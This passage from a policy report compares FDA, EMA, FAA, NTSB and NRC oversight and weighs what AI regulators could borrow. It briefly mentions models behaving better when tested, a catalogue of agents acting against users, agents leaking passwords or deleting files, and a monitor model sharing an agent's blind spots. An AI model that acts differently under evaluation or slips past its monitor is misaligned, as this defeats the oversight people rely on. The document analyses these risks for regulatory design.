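Rebuilding has been slow. The FDA still had more than 1,000 open jobs in November 2026 (Bilodeau 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*). Ten people held the top jobs at its two main review centres between the start of 2025 and May 2026 (BioSpace, *CBER, CDER directors work to right the ship*).

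So far the agency's output has held up better than its staffing. It made 79 decisions in the first half of 2026, compared with 85 a year earlier, but approved more novel drugs, according to BioSpace's *Despite chaos and churn, FDA decisions hold mostly steady in H1 2026* (2026). The FDA's *Performance Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Act FY 2025* shows that it met all ten of its review targets for applications received in fiscal 2024 and eight of ten for fiscal 2025, though the 2025 figures are preliminary. But decisions depend on work done months or years earlier, so some of the damage may not show yet.

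Staff also came under political pressure. Makary started a programme of very fast reviews for drugs that served "national priorities", and the White House repeatedly announced places in it for companies that agreed to cut their prices. The Independent's *Takeaways from the AP's report on turmoil surrounding the FDA's new fast-track* reports that two senior officials declined to sign the approvals, one after looking into the legal issues. Liu (2026) reports in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* that the FDA had quietly shelved the programme by November 2026. Most worries about capture, in which a regulator comes to serve those it should be independent of, concern the companies that pay the fees, but here the pressure came from the government.

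### Europe borrows its reviewers

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) organises reviews but leaves most of the assessing to national regulators. For each application, a committee of national experts normally chooses two of its members to lead. Each draws a team from a national agency, and the two teams write separate assessments. The committee then gives an opinion, and the European Commission grants the licence. The company pays a fee to the EMA, which passes part of it on to the national agencies that did the work.

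This gives every important drug two independent reviews, and it lets a small country keep a few excellent specialists without covering every disease. But the EMA depends on agencies it doesn't control. When Britain left the European Union, other countries' regulators had to take over the drugs that the British regulator had been handling. European assessors have also relied more than the FDA on companies' own analyses, and the EMA didn't begin a pilot for analysing raw patient data until 2022.

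The European Medicines Agency makes monitoring part of a drug's approval. Each drug gets a risk management plan, which lists the known and suspected dangers and any further studies the company must do, as *Comparison of safety profiles for dapagliflozin* explains. A similar plan could suit AI models, whose developers often know at release which risks they could not test.

### Drug-style approval for AI

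*Certified Safe* (2024) argues that governments should seriously consider requiring approval for frontier models, but only after putting several other measures in place. It draws on *An FDA for AI?*, by Carson Ezell and the same Daniel Carpenter who studied the deadlines. The FDA already approves narrower AI, and by May 2024 it had cleared more than 800 medical devices that use it.

The duty to supply data would transfer most easily to AI. AISI and CAISI depend on developers' consent and run many tests themselves. Under a drug-style law, developers would pay for most of the testing and hand over the full logs, and public staff would check them. Leaving failed runs out of a score can mislead, just as leaving out patients who drop out of a trial can. A reviewer with the logs could add the failed runs back and rerun a sample of the tests with better prompts or tools. The FDA can't repeat a three-year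 trial, but an AI test may take only days, so reanalysis could work better for AI than for drugs.

An institute that asks developers for usage totals has to trust how each of them counts. A regulator that copied Sentinel could instead write one program and have each developer run it on its own records. The program could, for example, count the accounts that ask for help with a certain kind of cyber attack. This would not cover open-weight models, because people can run them on their own computers and the developer has no record of that use.

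An AI regulator would find it harder to define what it was approving. A pill contains the same molecule year after year, but AI developers update their models, change the safeguards and connect new tools. The FDA has procedures for changes to approved drugs, and its fiscal 2024 targets covered 3,691 review decisions, far more than the number of new drugs. An AI regulator would need similar rules about which changes require a new review. These would be hard to write, because giving a model a new tool may matter more than retraining it.

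AI also has no counterpart to the controlled trial, in which one group gets the drug, a similar group does not, and everyone agrees beforehand on what counts as success. This difference is less important than it seems, because Congress required well-controlled studies eight years before the FDA defined them, and the legal duty gave companies and scientists a reason to work out the details. But the FDA was asking whether a drug helped with a particular disease, which is a much narrower question than whether a general-purpose model is safe. An AI model might also behave better because it is being tested, which a drug can't do.

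The FDA's timetable would be far too slow for AI. At the growth rates METR has estimated, the length of task that AI models can handle would grow by a factor of 2.7 to 7 during a ten-month review. Developers would keep using their newer models internally while the regulator examined an old one. A deadline of a few weeks would avoid this, but it would put reviewers under much more pressure than FDA reviewers have ever faced, and the regulator would need its staff and tests ready before the application arrived.

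That readiness would be expensive. The FDA's spending on drug review in 2025 came to about $15 million per full-size application, roughly CAISI's total funding for a year. The FDA's figure also covers safety monitoring, meetings with companies and changes to existing drugs, so reviewing a single application costs less, but an AI regulator would have to do most of this other work too.

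## Aviation: public research, delegated testing and accident investigation

The FDA alone reviews medicines, studies test methods and watches for side effects. In American aviation, several public bodies share the comparable work. Research came before regulation, as Congress set up a committee to study flight in 1915 but did not require aircraft to have certificates until 1926.

### Wind tunnels before certificates

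The National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA) began with 12 volunteers and a budget of $5,000, according to NASA, the US space agency that later absorbed it. Its first wind tunnel opened in June 1920 at Langley in Virginia. NASA (2023) describes that tunnel as neither unique nor advanced, but the engineers who used it later designed better ones. By 1927 NACA had a tunnel big enough for a full-size fuselage with its engine and propeller.

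Many aircraft engines of the time had a ring of exposed cylinders. The airflow cooled them, but they caused a lot of drag. NACA engineers used the new tunnel to develop a cover, or cowling, that reduced the drag and still let the engine cool. When they fitted it to a Curtiss biplane in 1928, the top speed rose from 118 to 137 miles per hour. By 1932 nearly every aircraft with this kind of engine had a version of the cowling, according to Defense Media Network.

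No law required manufacturers to adopt it. A faster aircraft that cost less to run was easy to sell, so this is a favourable case for public research. A rule may be needed to get manufacturers to adopt a finding that makes a product safer but more expensive.

The Air Commerce Act of 1926 introduced the certificates, according to a history from the National Academies. By then the government employed people who knew how to measure aircraft. NACA kept growing until October 1958, when NASA took over its laboratories, 8,000 employees and $100 million annual budget, according to NASA's *110 Years Ago The National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics Founded* (2025).

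### How an aircraft gets its certificate

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) now certifies American aircraft. For a new airliner, the process goes roughly like this:

1. The manufacturer applies for a type certificate, which covers the design.
2. The FAA decides which safety rules apply, and writes special conditions for features that the rules did not foresee.
3. The manufacturer proposes how to show that the design meets each rule, by calculation, laboratory test or test flight. The FAA decides which results to check itself and which to leave to approved company staff.
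4. The manufacturer does the tests. A wing, for example, must bear one and a half times the heaviest load expected in service, so engineers may bend a full-size wing in a rig. FAA pilots also fly the aircraft.
5. The FAA issues the type certificate when the manufacturer has shown compliance with every rule.
6. The factory needs a production certificate, and each aircraft that leaves it needs an airworthiness certificate before it may fly.
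7. If a fault appears later, the FAA can order airlines to inspect or repair every aircraft of that type.

The FAA's safety and certification organisation has about 7,500 staff and a budget of $1.8 billion in 2026, according to the FAA's *Budget Estimates Fiscal Year 2027*. Only some of these staff certify aircraft, because the organisation also licenses pilots and mechanics, inspects airlines and oversees air traffic control.

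Most of the FAA's money comes from a trust fund financed by taxes on tickets, freight and fuel. In 2026 the fund covers about 95% of the agency's operating costs. These taxes work more like a levy than the fees drug companies pay. Congress still decides each year how much the FAA may spend.

The trust fund also pays for the FAA's research, which received $290 million in 2026. For 2027 the administration asked for $165 million. The 174 research staff would keep their jobs, and almost all of the cut would come from outside contracts.

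Manufacturers test most of an aircraft in their own facilities. The FAA's laboratory campus, the William J. Hughes Technical Center in New Jersey, does work that no single manufacturer would do for everyone. It tests new air traffic control systems before controllers use them, then keeps a working copy of each to test upgrades and help with problems in the field. Its fire researchers develop test methods and study hazards such as burning lithium batteries in cargo. The fire research programme has 19 staff and costs about $6.6 million a year. Maintaining the centre's laboratories, buildings and utilities costs more, and Congress provided about $43 million for this in 2026.

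### Why company staff do much of the checking

American regulators have delegated some certification work since the 1920s. For a long time the FAA mainly appointed individual engineers, who stayed on a manufacturer's payroll but answered to the FAA for their findings. A 2003 law required the FAA to develop a way of certifying whole design organisations. In response, the FAA created Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) in 2005, as the Congressional Research Service's *Delegation of Federal Aviation Administration Certification Authorities to Aviation Manufacturers* (2019) explains. Under ODA the FAA authorises a unit within a company, and the company manages the people in it. Boeing's unit can work on type, production and airworthiness certificates.

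The FAA delegates mainly because it has too few staff to do all the work itself. In March 2019 its acting head, Daniel Elwell, told senators that ending delegation would take roughly 10,000 more employees, which is more than its whole safety organisation employs today, and another $1.8 billion. The Congressional Research Service notes that a 2015 audit found the FAA had no comprehensive process for working out how many certification staff it needed, even for the work it kept.

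Manufacturers wanted delegation to go further. A Textron executive asked Congress to support "fully delegating" certification work to company units, according to AVweb's *FAA Doesn't Do Most Aircraft Certification Work*. The technical argument for this is good, because the engineers who know a system best usually work for the company that designed it, but that company also has an interest in getting its certificate on time.

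### The 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX is an update of an airliner that first flew in 1967. Its larger engines sit further forward and tend to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing therefore added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving part of the tail. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings from a single sensor made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly, and two planes crashed, killing 346 people. Regulators grounded the MAX for 20 months.

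The FAA delegated more of the work as certification went on. Boeing's unit was responsible for 28 of 87 certification plans early in the programme and 79 of 91 by November 2016. The FAA eventually delegated the safety assessment of MCAS too.

Meanwhile Boeing had made MCAS more powerful. The original design worked only at high speed and could move the tail by 0.6 degrees. Boeing extended it to low speeds and let it move the tail by 2.5 degrees at a time. The Transportation Department's inspector general later found that the FAA's flight-test staff knew of the change but key certification engineers did not. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group that decides what training pilots need.

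The FAA asked a panel from ten aviation authorities, with experts from NASA, to examine what had gone wrong. The panel's report, the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), criticised both Boeing and the FAA. According to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019), the FAA knew too little about MCAS, and was too little involved, to judge whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were adequate. Insurance Journal (2019) reported that the panel also found too few FAA specialists on the project and signs of "undue pressures" on Boeing employees doing the FAA's work. Boeing's certification documents contained no evaluation of MCAS as one complete function.

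Boeing had used a simulator to test how pilots would react to MCAS, but the tests left out the other alarms that a failed sensor sets off. In the real emergencies, crews had to deal with all of them at once.

Finding the faults did not require new science. The FAA (2021) listed the reliance on one sensor as the first safety issue and the repeated commands as the second. The redesigned software compares two sensors and acts only once each time they detect a high angle of attack. A reviewer with a full description of MCAS could have asked what would happen if the sensor failed, so delegation did the most damage by leaving the FAA without enough knowledge of the system to raise that question.

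### What the 2020 law changed

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including those that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must check the assumptions about how people will react before it can delegate work on new and unusual safety-critical features. It also approves each member of a company's unit. Members have a right to speak to the FAA directly, and the FAA can fine a manufacturer that interferes with them.

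The law kept delegation, and about 75 organisations still have this authority, according to JDA Solutions' *FAA’s lethargic Aircraft Certification must have IMMEDIATE HELP*. JDA, an aviation consultancy that wants the FAA to use these organisations more, points out that the inquiries into the MAX did not find the same failings at other companies.

An expert panel created by the law reported in 2024 that Boeing had reorganised its unit to reduce the risk of retaliation, but that some risk remained. In November 2025 the FAA revised its order on how it oversees all such units, and its budget request for 2027 includes more inspectors on factory floors at Boeing and other manufacturers. In 2019 the FAA had taken back responsibility for issuing airworthiness certificates for each new MAX, but in September 2025 it let Boeing issue some of them again.

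The FAA's own expertise remains a weak point. In 2021 the GAO, Congress's audit office, recommended that the FAA measure skill gaps in all its critical occupations, and in 2026 the GAO was still asking for this. The FAA also has a growing backlog of aircraft to certify.

### Investigators who cannot regulate

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents but can't make rules or punish anyone. Congress created it within the Department of Transportation in 1967 and made it independent in 1974, so it can criticise the FAA without answering to the same department. After a crash, its investigators examine the wreckage and flight recorders and can subpoena evidence. Manufacturers and airlines supply experts, but the NTSB's own staff do the analysis. A five-member board then decides the probable cause and makes recommendations.

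In 2026 the NTSB has $145 million and funding for 445 staff, including about $40 million and 132 staff for aviation (*Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*, NTSB, 2026). Each year it opens more than 1,300 domestic investigations, covering every kind of transport, and helps with about 450 abroad. Its budget averages roughly $83,000 per case across domestic and foreign cases, although a major airline crash must cost far more. The NTSB's total budget is about 8% of that of the FAA's safety organisation.

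By September 2025 the NTSB had made 15,682 safety recommendations. Many became standard equipment or practice, but some take a long time to be adopted. On 29 January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington, killing 67 people. The NTSB has recommended since 2008 that aircraft carry equipment to receive the positions of nearby aircraft, according to WTOP News' *NTSB chair slams House aviation bill as ‘watered-down’ after 67 deaths* (2026), and it concluded that this equipment would have prevented the collision. It also blamed the FAA for putting a helicopter route close to the airport and for failing to act on its own data.

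The FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, largely accepted the criticism. He told senators that the problem was "not a lack of data" but a failure to act on it (*Testimony of Bryan Bedford, FAA Administrator*). The FAA closed helicopter routes and stopped controllers in busy airspace from relying on pilots to keep helicopters and airliners apart by sight.

Congress was slower to act. The Senate passed a bill requiring the equipment, but it fell one vote short of the two-thirds it needed in the House. The House passed its own bill in April 2026 by 396 votes to 10. Shepardson (2026), in *NTSB chair urges Congress to pass aviation safety legislation*, reported that the two chambers still had not agreed in late July, six months after the NTSB issued its 50 recommendations on the collision.

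### Reports of accidents that nearly happened

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early after its crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. It hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots but had no way to warn TWA's.

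The FAA agreed to pay for a national reporting system and asked NASA to run it, because pilots might not trust the agency that could take away their licences. The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew submit reports voluntarily, and each report takes about half an hour to write. An analyst removes anything that could identify the reporter and, if the problem looks serious, alerts whoever can fix it. NASA also puts selected reports in a public database.

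People who report have some protection from fines and from losing their licences. The system excludes accidents and crimes, so a pilot can't use a report to escape punishment for a crash.

The system received about 400 reports a month at first and now usually receives more than 10,000. By April 2026 it had received over 2.3 million and issued more than 8,150 alerts, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). NASA puts the cost of the processing contract at about $3 million a year. For roughly 126,000 reports, that is about $24 each. Airlines that already collect reports from their staff forward about 85% of them electronically, which helps keep the cost down.

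The reports show what kinds of mistake people make, but like reports of drug side effects, they can't show how common a problem is. NASA credits them with contributing to a 1981 rule against non-essential cockpit tasks during critical phases of flight, though nobody can count the accidents that the system has prevented. Railways, hospitals and fire services have since built similar systems.

### What could work for AI

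An AI accident board could investigate failures without the power to approve models, so a government could create one before settling the harder question of licensing. Developers would have to preserve the model version, its instructions and the logs of its actions, much as airliners carry flight recorders. Investigators would then have an advantage over the NTSB, because they could rerun the failure hundreds of times, changing one thing at a time.

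Such a board would probably start small, which carries a political risk. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial disasters, has a budget of $14.4 million, close to CAISI's. In 2026, a House committee took up a proposal to cut that budget by more than 40%, just after the board began investigating a paper mill implosion that killed 11 people, according to The Seattle Times' *Congress Considers Drastic Budget Cuts to Chemical Safety Board*. The president wanted to abolish the board.

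AI may need confidential reporting even more than aviation does, because an AI agent can leak a password or delete the wrong file without anyone outside the company finding out, whereas a plane crash is hard to miss. The aviation system would cost little to copy, but two of its protections would be harder to reproduce. The first is leniency, which the FAA can offer pilots because it has the power to punish them. Most AI engineers have no licence to lose and are more likely to fear their employer, so they would need legal protection against dismissal or a lawsuit for breaking a confidentiality agreement. The second is anonymity. Removing names hides a pilot among many thousands of others, but there are so few frontier AI developers that a detailed report could still reveal the company and perhaps the team.

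Shared test facilities should work well for AI too. Several institutes could use one set of simulated company networks, as many aircraft designers used NACA's results. The facility could also keep old models and tests in working order to help testers compare new results with earlier ones. The Technical Center's budget shows the need to plan for upkeep as well as construction.

Delegation, whether to developers' own staff or to outside auditors, is riskier to copy. The FAA had decades of experience with airliners and still lost track of a system that changed during certification, and an AI regulator would have less experience. The MAX took about five years to certify, while developers may update a model several times a year. A rule that reviewed only the updated parts could miss how they interact with the rest of the system. The MAX raised the same concern about updates to old aircraft designs.

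Aircraft engineers also understand the physics of a wing well enough to calculate the load at which it will break, and they can break one to check. Nobody can do the equivalent for a frontier model. The contrast is weaker for flight software and the pilots who use it, and the 737 MAX failed in both of these areas.

A bigger difference between aviation and AI is how much experience each has to draw on. The NTSB has investigated about 153,000 aviation accidents and incidents, and manufacturers have records of how often parts fail over millions of hours in service. Engineers can use these records to support a claim that a catastrophic failure will happen less than once in a billion flight hours. METR's collection of AI agents acting against their users' intentions has 44 cases, and many of the models involved will be obsolete before anyone has comparable records for them.

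## Nuclear power: a regulator with its own research office

To check a company's safety claims, a regulator needs some way of testing them itself. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects commercial reactors, has a research office for this purpose, as required by law. Congress created the commission and the office in 1974, after the previous regulator had mishandled evidence that reactors' emergency cooling might not work.

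### One agency with two jobs

In 1954 Congress told the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both to encourage nuclear power and to regulate its safety, as NRC's *History* explains. *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, 2026) describes how these jobs conflicted as early as 1956, over Fermi 1, a new type of reactor planned about 30 miles from Detroit. The AEC's own safety advisers said they had too little information to conclude that it could run safely. The AEC's chairman had already agreed to attend the groundbreaking, and the AEC granted the permit. Two of the reactor's 103 fuel assemblies later melted, though no radiation escaped.

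In the late 1960s utilities ordered reactors faster than the AEC could review them. According to the NRC's history of nuclear regulation, the AEC's caseload grew by about 600% between 1965 and 1970 while its regulatory staff grew by only 50%, so each employee had more than four times as much work. Companies were also designing much larger plants, of up to 1,000 megawatts, when they had operating experience only with plants of about 200 megawatts or less.

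### The emergency cooling hearings

A reactor's fuel stays hot after the chain reaction stops. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, an emergency system has to pump in more water before the fuel melts. Engineers had been confident that a small reactor's containment building would hold in the radioactive material even if the emergency system failed. In 1967 an AEC task force concluded that they couldn't count on this with large reactors, so their safety depended on the emergency cooling.

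Nobody had tested emergency cooling at close to the scale of a real plant. The AEC had been planning a test reactor in Idaho, called LOFT ("loss of fluid test"), since the early 1960s. It was years late, partly because of weak management and partly because the AEC had moved money from safety research to a new kind of reactor that it hoped would supply almost unlimited energy.

In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers preparing for LOFT ran small experiments on an electrically heated model core, which was 9 inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor. They let the water escape through a break and injected emergency coolant. Steam pressure kept about 90% of the coolant from reaching the core, and it flowed out through the same break.

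The model differed from a real reactor in many ways, so the result didn't prove that real cooling systems would fail. But nobody had predicted it, which cast doubt on the calculations that companies and the AEC used to claim the systems would work.

The AEC tried to keep the results quiet and withheld them even from the congressional committee that oversaw it. In June 1971 it issued interim rules for emergency cooling before its own task force had finished studying the problem. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning group, called the rules vague and meaningless, and some scientists at the AEC's laboratories shared its doubts. The AEC then held public hearings, which took 135 days over a year and a half and produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript. Disagreements among the AEC's own experts came out in the hearings and made the front pages.

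The final rule made only small changes to the interim rule, though some mattered. The AEC might have kept more of the public's trust if it had admitted at the start that the evidence was thin. It was also losing trust for other reasons, including disputes over radiation limits and a plan to bury nuclear waste in a Kansas salt mine that turned out to be unsuitable.

### The split of 1974

In 1974 Congress abolished the AEC and gave its regulatory work to the NRC, which opened in January 1975. Promotion and most research went to a separate agency that later became part of the Department of Energy. Safety was one motive, but after the Arab oil embargo President Nixon also wanted an agency that could concentrate on licensing and presumably do it faster.

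Section 205 of the 1974 law created the Office of Nuclear Regulatory Research (OpenJurist, *42 USC 5845*). Its director recommends the research the NRC needs for licensing and regulation, and can carry it out or contract for it. Other federal agencies must provide research services if the NRC asks and pays for them, and must give the NRC access to their facilities.

The split left the national laboratories with the side that promoted nuclear power, so the NRC got none of its own. It chooses the research questions but often pays Department of Energy laboratories to answer them.

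### How the research office checks a claim

Suppose a company applies to build a reactor and calculates that, after a pipe break, the metal tubes around the fuel would reach 1,100°C, about 100 degrees below the legal limit. NRC staff can model the plant themselves in a different computer program, developed for the NRC, and simulate the same accident. If they get 1,190°C, they look for the reason, which might be that the company assumed emergency water would reach the fuel sooner. They can then ask the company to justify that assumption or run an experiment.

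Because the NRC's program could also be wrong, the research office pays for experiments, compares the program's predictions with the measurements and corrects the program where they disagree. It also does what the NRC calls anticipatory research, on designs and problems that reviewers expect to face later. Its topics include fires, earthquakes, ageing materials, cybersecurity and human error.

The emergency cooling question shows how long this can take. The 1973 rule limited the temperature of the fuel tubes to 2,200°F (about 1,204°C), 100°F below the interim limit. Because the science was uncertain, the rule also made companies use pessimistic assumptions, such as 20% more leftover heat from the fuel than the standard estimate. LOFT ran its first loss-of-coolant test with a nuclear core in December 1978. In that test and later ones, the fuel stayed cooler than the pessimistic methods predicted.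 In 1988 the NRC changed the rule to let companies use realistic calculations if they also estimated the uncertainty.

That was 21 years after the task force had raised the problem. The research led to a looser rule, which is one reason a regulated industry may benefit from paying for such research.

### The Reactor Safety Study and Three Mile Island

The AEC had also commissioned a study in 1972 to estimate how likely a severe accident was. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led it. His team listed events that could start an accident, worked out which safety systems would then have to fail for the core to melt, and estimated the probability of each failure.

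Suppose a large pipe breaks once in 10,000 years of a reactor's operation, and each of two emergency pumps fails to start one time in 100. If the pumps fail independently, both fail one time in 10,000, and the core melts once in 100 million years. But if both pumps also depend on the same electrical cables, which fail one time in 1,000, both pumps fail about 11 times in 10,000, and a meltdown is 11 times as likely. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, and it is easy to miss. In March 1975 a technician at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama set fire to cable insulation while using a lighted candle to look for air leaks. The fire burned for more than seven hours and nearly disabled one reactor's safety equipment.

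The final study, published that October, put the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. Its summary described the risks of nuclear power as very small compared with those of fires, dam failures or plane crashes. Critics objected that the study had missed many ways an accident could happen, and that its data did not support the comparisons in the summary. In 1978 a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis found the method sound but said the study had understated its uncertainty. The NRC withdrew its full endorsement of the summary in January 1979.

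Two months later, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The control panel didn't make this clear. The emergency cooling started as designed, but the operators cut it to a trickle, and about half of the core melted. The containment building held, and very little radiation escaped.

By the study's estimate, a fleet of 70 reactors running for seven years would have had about a 2.4% chance of a meltdown, so one accident counts against the estimate but doesn't refute it. The accident improved the method's reputation. Regulators had worried mainly about large pipe breaks, but this accident began with a small fault that people made worse. Longstreth and colleagues note that later analysis found the study had pointed to this type of risk. In 1995 the NRC formally encouraged the use of such risk estimates, and since 2000 it has graded problems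 at reactors by how much they matter for safety.

The accident also led the NRC to expand its research on damaged fuel, hydrogen and the release of radioactive material, and to commission studies of small breaks. Similar malfunctions had already happened at other plants, but nobody had put the reports together, so the NRC set up an office to review operating data. It also stationed at least two inspectors at every plant.

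### What the regulator costs and who pays

The figures below come from the NRC's *Congressional Budget Justification Fiscal Year 2027*. The research lines are sums across the NRC's programmes.

| | 2026, enacted | 2027, requested |
|---|---|---|
| Total budget | $971.5 million | $892.3 million |
| Staff (full-time equivalents) | 2,802 | 2,606 |
| Paid by fees | $818.9 million (84%) | $756.2 million (85%) |
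| Research | $66.2 million (6.8%) | $54.8 million (6.1%) |
| Research staff | 163 | 141 |
| Annual fee per power reactor | $5.55 million | $5.19 million |

The NRC doesn't give a single figure for outside research contracts, but a rough estimate is possible. If research staff cost about as much as the NRC's reactor supervisors and support staff, who cost $234,000 each, they took up about $38 million of the 2026 research budget. That would leave about $28 million for experiments, computer programs and other outside costs.

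The NRC charges companies by the hour to review applications and inspect plants. Operators also pay an annual fee for each of the 95 power reactors, which covers most of the work that isn't for a specific company, including research. Annual fees make up about three quarters of what operators pay for power reactors and give the NRC a steady income, as the annual charges on approved drugs do for the FDA. Taxpayers fund some of the remaining work, including preparing rules and methods for advanced reactors.

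Congress still sets the NRC's budget, so fees have not made the agency independent of politicians. In 1998 Senator Pete Domenici threatened to cut that budget by a third unless the NRC changed how it oversaw reactors. Plant operators had complained for years that inspectors punished them over trivial matters, while Congress's auditors had just criticised the NRC for tolerating declining performance at some plants. The NRC replaced its oversight system within two years. The industry liked the new system, and so did a former head of nuclear safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists.

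### Complaints about new designs, and the changes since 2019

Developers of new reactors say fees and reviews hold them back. The NRC wrote most of its rules for reactors cooled by ordinary water. In 2016 Ashley Finan of the Clean Air Task Force, an environmental group, told senators that applying those rules to other designs was like judging electric cars by the specifications for catalytic converters. A start-up may also have to pay for the hours NRC staff spend learning about its design, years before it sells any electricity.

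Congress and the president have responded with several changes:

- A 2019 law told the NRC to create a licensing route for any type of reactor. It also limited the annual fee for existing reactors. The NRC finished the new route in March 2026.
- A 2024 law lowered the hourly charge for developers of advanced reactors until 2030. In 2025 the reduced rate was $148, less than half the normal one, so a review that took 20,000 hours would cost about $3 million instead of more than $6 million.
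- The same law had the NRC rewrite its mission statement, which since January 2025 has included "enabling" the use of nuclear power.
- In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months and on licence renewals within 12. Limits on the fees it can collect enforce the deadlines, according to POWER's *NRC Launches Major Reorganization as Licensing Deadlines and Reform Workload Intensify* (2026).

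A slow review costs the applicant money under hourly billing, but once a limit on fees applies, the NRC bears the extra cost. The limit should discourage waste, but it also puts pressure on reviewers when a difficult application needs more time.

It isn't clear how much the regulator was to blame for the shortage of new reactors. The NRC grew from about 3,100 staff in 2005 to more than 4,000 in 2010, and utilities applied to build 28 reactors. Most of these plans collapsed after a recession and cheap gas made nuclear power less attractive. But those applicants were large utilities, and a review is a much bigger burden for a small company with an untried design. Longstreth and colleagues want Congress to reduce or abolish application fees and fund the NRC from general taxation. They also warn that too much reorganisation could slow the NRC down.

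These changes have reduced the research office's standing. The NRC now classes it as a support office and says it will "right-size" the research programme and make more use of the Department of Energy's work, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *NRC Reorganization Aligns Staff to Changes in Commission’s Strategic Direction* (2026). The firm adds that the NRC cannot abolish the office without new legislation. In November 2026 the NRC published a rule that will end its safety advisers' three-yearly reviews of reactor research. The rule takes effect in February 2027 unless it draws significant objections, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026).

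A rule the NRC completed in October 2026 lets applicants reuse test data from reactor projects run by the Energy and Defense Departments. The NRC says it will still review each application independently. Critics fear that the agency will accept data from departments with different safety standards, and that some of the data will be classified, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. Repeating every fuel test would be wasteful, but the NRC needs staff who can recognise weak experiments run by others.

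Many of those people have left. The NRC's staff fell from 2,957 in July 2024 to 2,477 in June 2026, according to the GAO figures in Freedom Bunker's *The NRC Lost A Sixth Of Its Staff* (2026). FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism* reports that Commissioner Bradley Crowell told senators many of those who left were senior experts. The NRC has also considered cutting its annual inspection hours by 40%, according to an internal document described in Nilsen's *Trump has undermined the agency* (2026).

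### Expert bodies outside the regulator

Some countries keep much of their nuclear expertise in a technical support organisation, a public or non-profit body that does safety analysis for the regulator. Germany's is GRS, a non-profit company founded in the 1970s. The federal government and the technical inspection associations each own just under half of it, and two states own the rest. GRS develops its own programs for simulating reactor accidents and gets most of its income from federal contracts. Germany closed its last power reactors in 2023, but GRS still works on waste, dismantling and the safety of reactors abroad. A ministry can buy expertise from such a body without employing every specialist itself, but the body then depends on the ministry for contracts.

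France had a larger research body, IRSN, with about 1,700 staff. Its main predecessor was part of the French atomic energy commission, which develops nuclear technology, until the government separated the two in 2002. IRSN did research and gave technical opinions, and a much smaller regulator, ASN, made the decisions. IRSN normally published its opinions, so the public could see when ASN didn't follow them.

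In 2023 the French government proposed merging the two. It was planning new reactors and wanted faster decisions, fewer handoffs between institutions and a single employer for scarce specialists. IRSN's staff went on strike. Opponents argued that experts who worked for the decision-makers might shape their findings to suit a decision, and that a long reorganisation would distract everyone just as the workload was growing. The National Assembly rejected the plan that spring, but parliament passed it in 2024, and the merged body, ASNR, opened on 1 January 2025.

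The NRC has always had its researchers in-house, so a merged body can work. But in its merger, France gave up a second institution that could disagree in public. To make up for this, the law requires ASNR to keep its expert assessments distinct from its decisions. How well that works will depend on whether ASNR publishes the assessments even when it doesn't follow them.

### Which parts suit AI

The AEC's history is a warning to any government that puts AI assessment in a department whose main job is to promote technology. Such a department can weaken safety work without suppressing any findings, by repeatedly moving money elsewhere, as the AEC did with LOFT. The US Commerce Department houses CAISI and also promotes American exports, which is one argument for moving CAISI to another department.

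Governments could fairly easily copy the NRC's model of a research office with a legal basis. That legal basis would make an AI institute harder to abolish, but it would not protect the institute's budget, since the NRC's research budget could still fall by 17% in one year. Even after such a cut, the NRC would spend more than three times as much on research as CAISI's entire budget of about $15 million, although most of the reactors it regulates use decades-old technology.

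NRC staff can check a claim about a plant's safety by simulating a pipe break from a description of the plant. A frontier model's behavior can't be calculated from a description in this way, so an AI regulator would have to test the model itself. It would therefore depend more on access to what it regulates than a nuclear regulator does.

Rasmussen's method would be hard to apply too, because nobody can yet list the ways a frontier model might fail or put a reliable probability on each. The idea of common-mode failure is still useful, though. Suppose an AI agent attempts something dangerous in one task out of 100, and a second model monitoring it misses one dangerous action in 100. If the failures are independent, one task in 10,000 goes wrong unnoticed. But if the developer trained both models on similar data, the monitor may miss exactly the actions that the agent wrongly treats as safe,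 and the true figure could be close to one in 100. An institute could measure this by testing the two models together.

LOFT's results were still useful when they arrived because reactors had changed so little. A frontier model would be obsolete long before a project of that length ended, so an AI research office would need to work mostly on methods it could reuse on later models. Fees would also be much less dependable, because they would come from a few fast-changing AI companies rather than 95 reactors that run for decades.

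Like IRSN before the merger, Britain's AISI has experts but no power to compel. If Britain creates an AI regulator, the government will have to decide whether to put AISI inside it. A separate AISI could publish its findings before the regulator acted on them, but the two would compete for the same few specialists.

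## The AI Security Institute in the United Kingdom

In 2023 the British government gave £100 million to a taskforce on frontier AI, and that November it turned the taskforce into a permanent institute, AISI. Because AISI was a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), ministers could create it with a budget and an announcement, without an act of Parliament, which helps explain why it started so quickly. For the same reason, a later prime minister could move it to the Cabinet Office in July 2026 without legislation.

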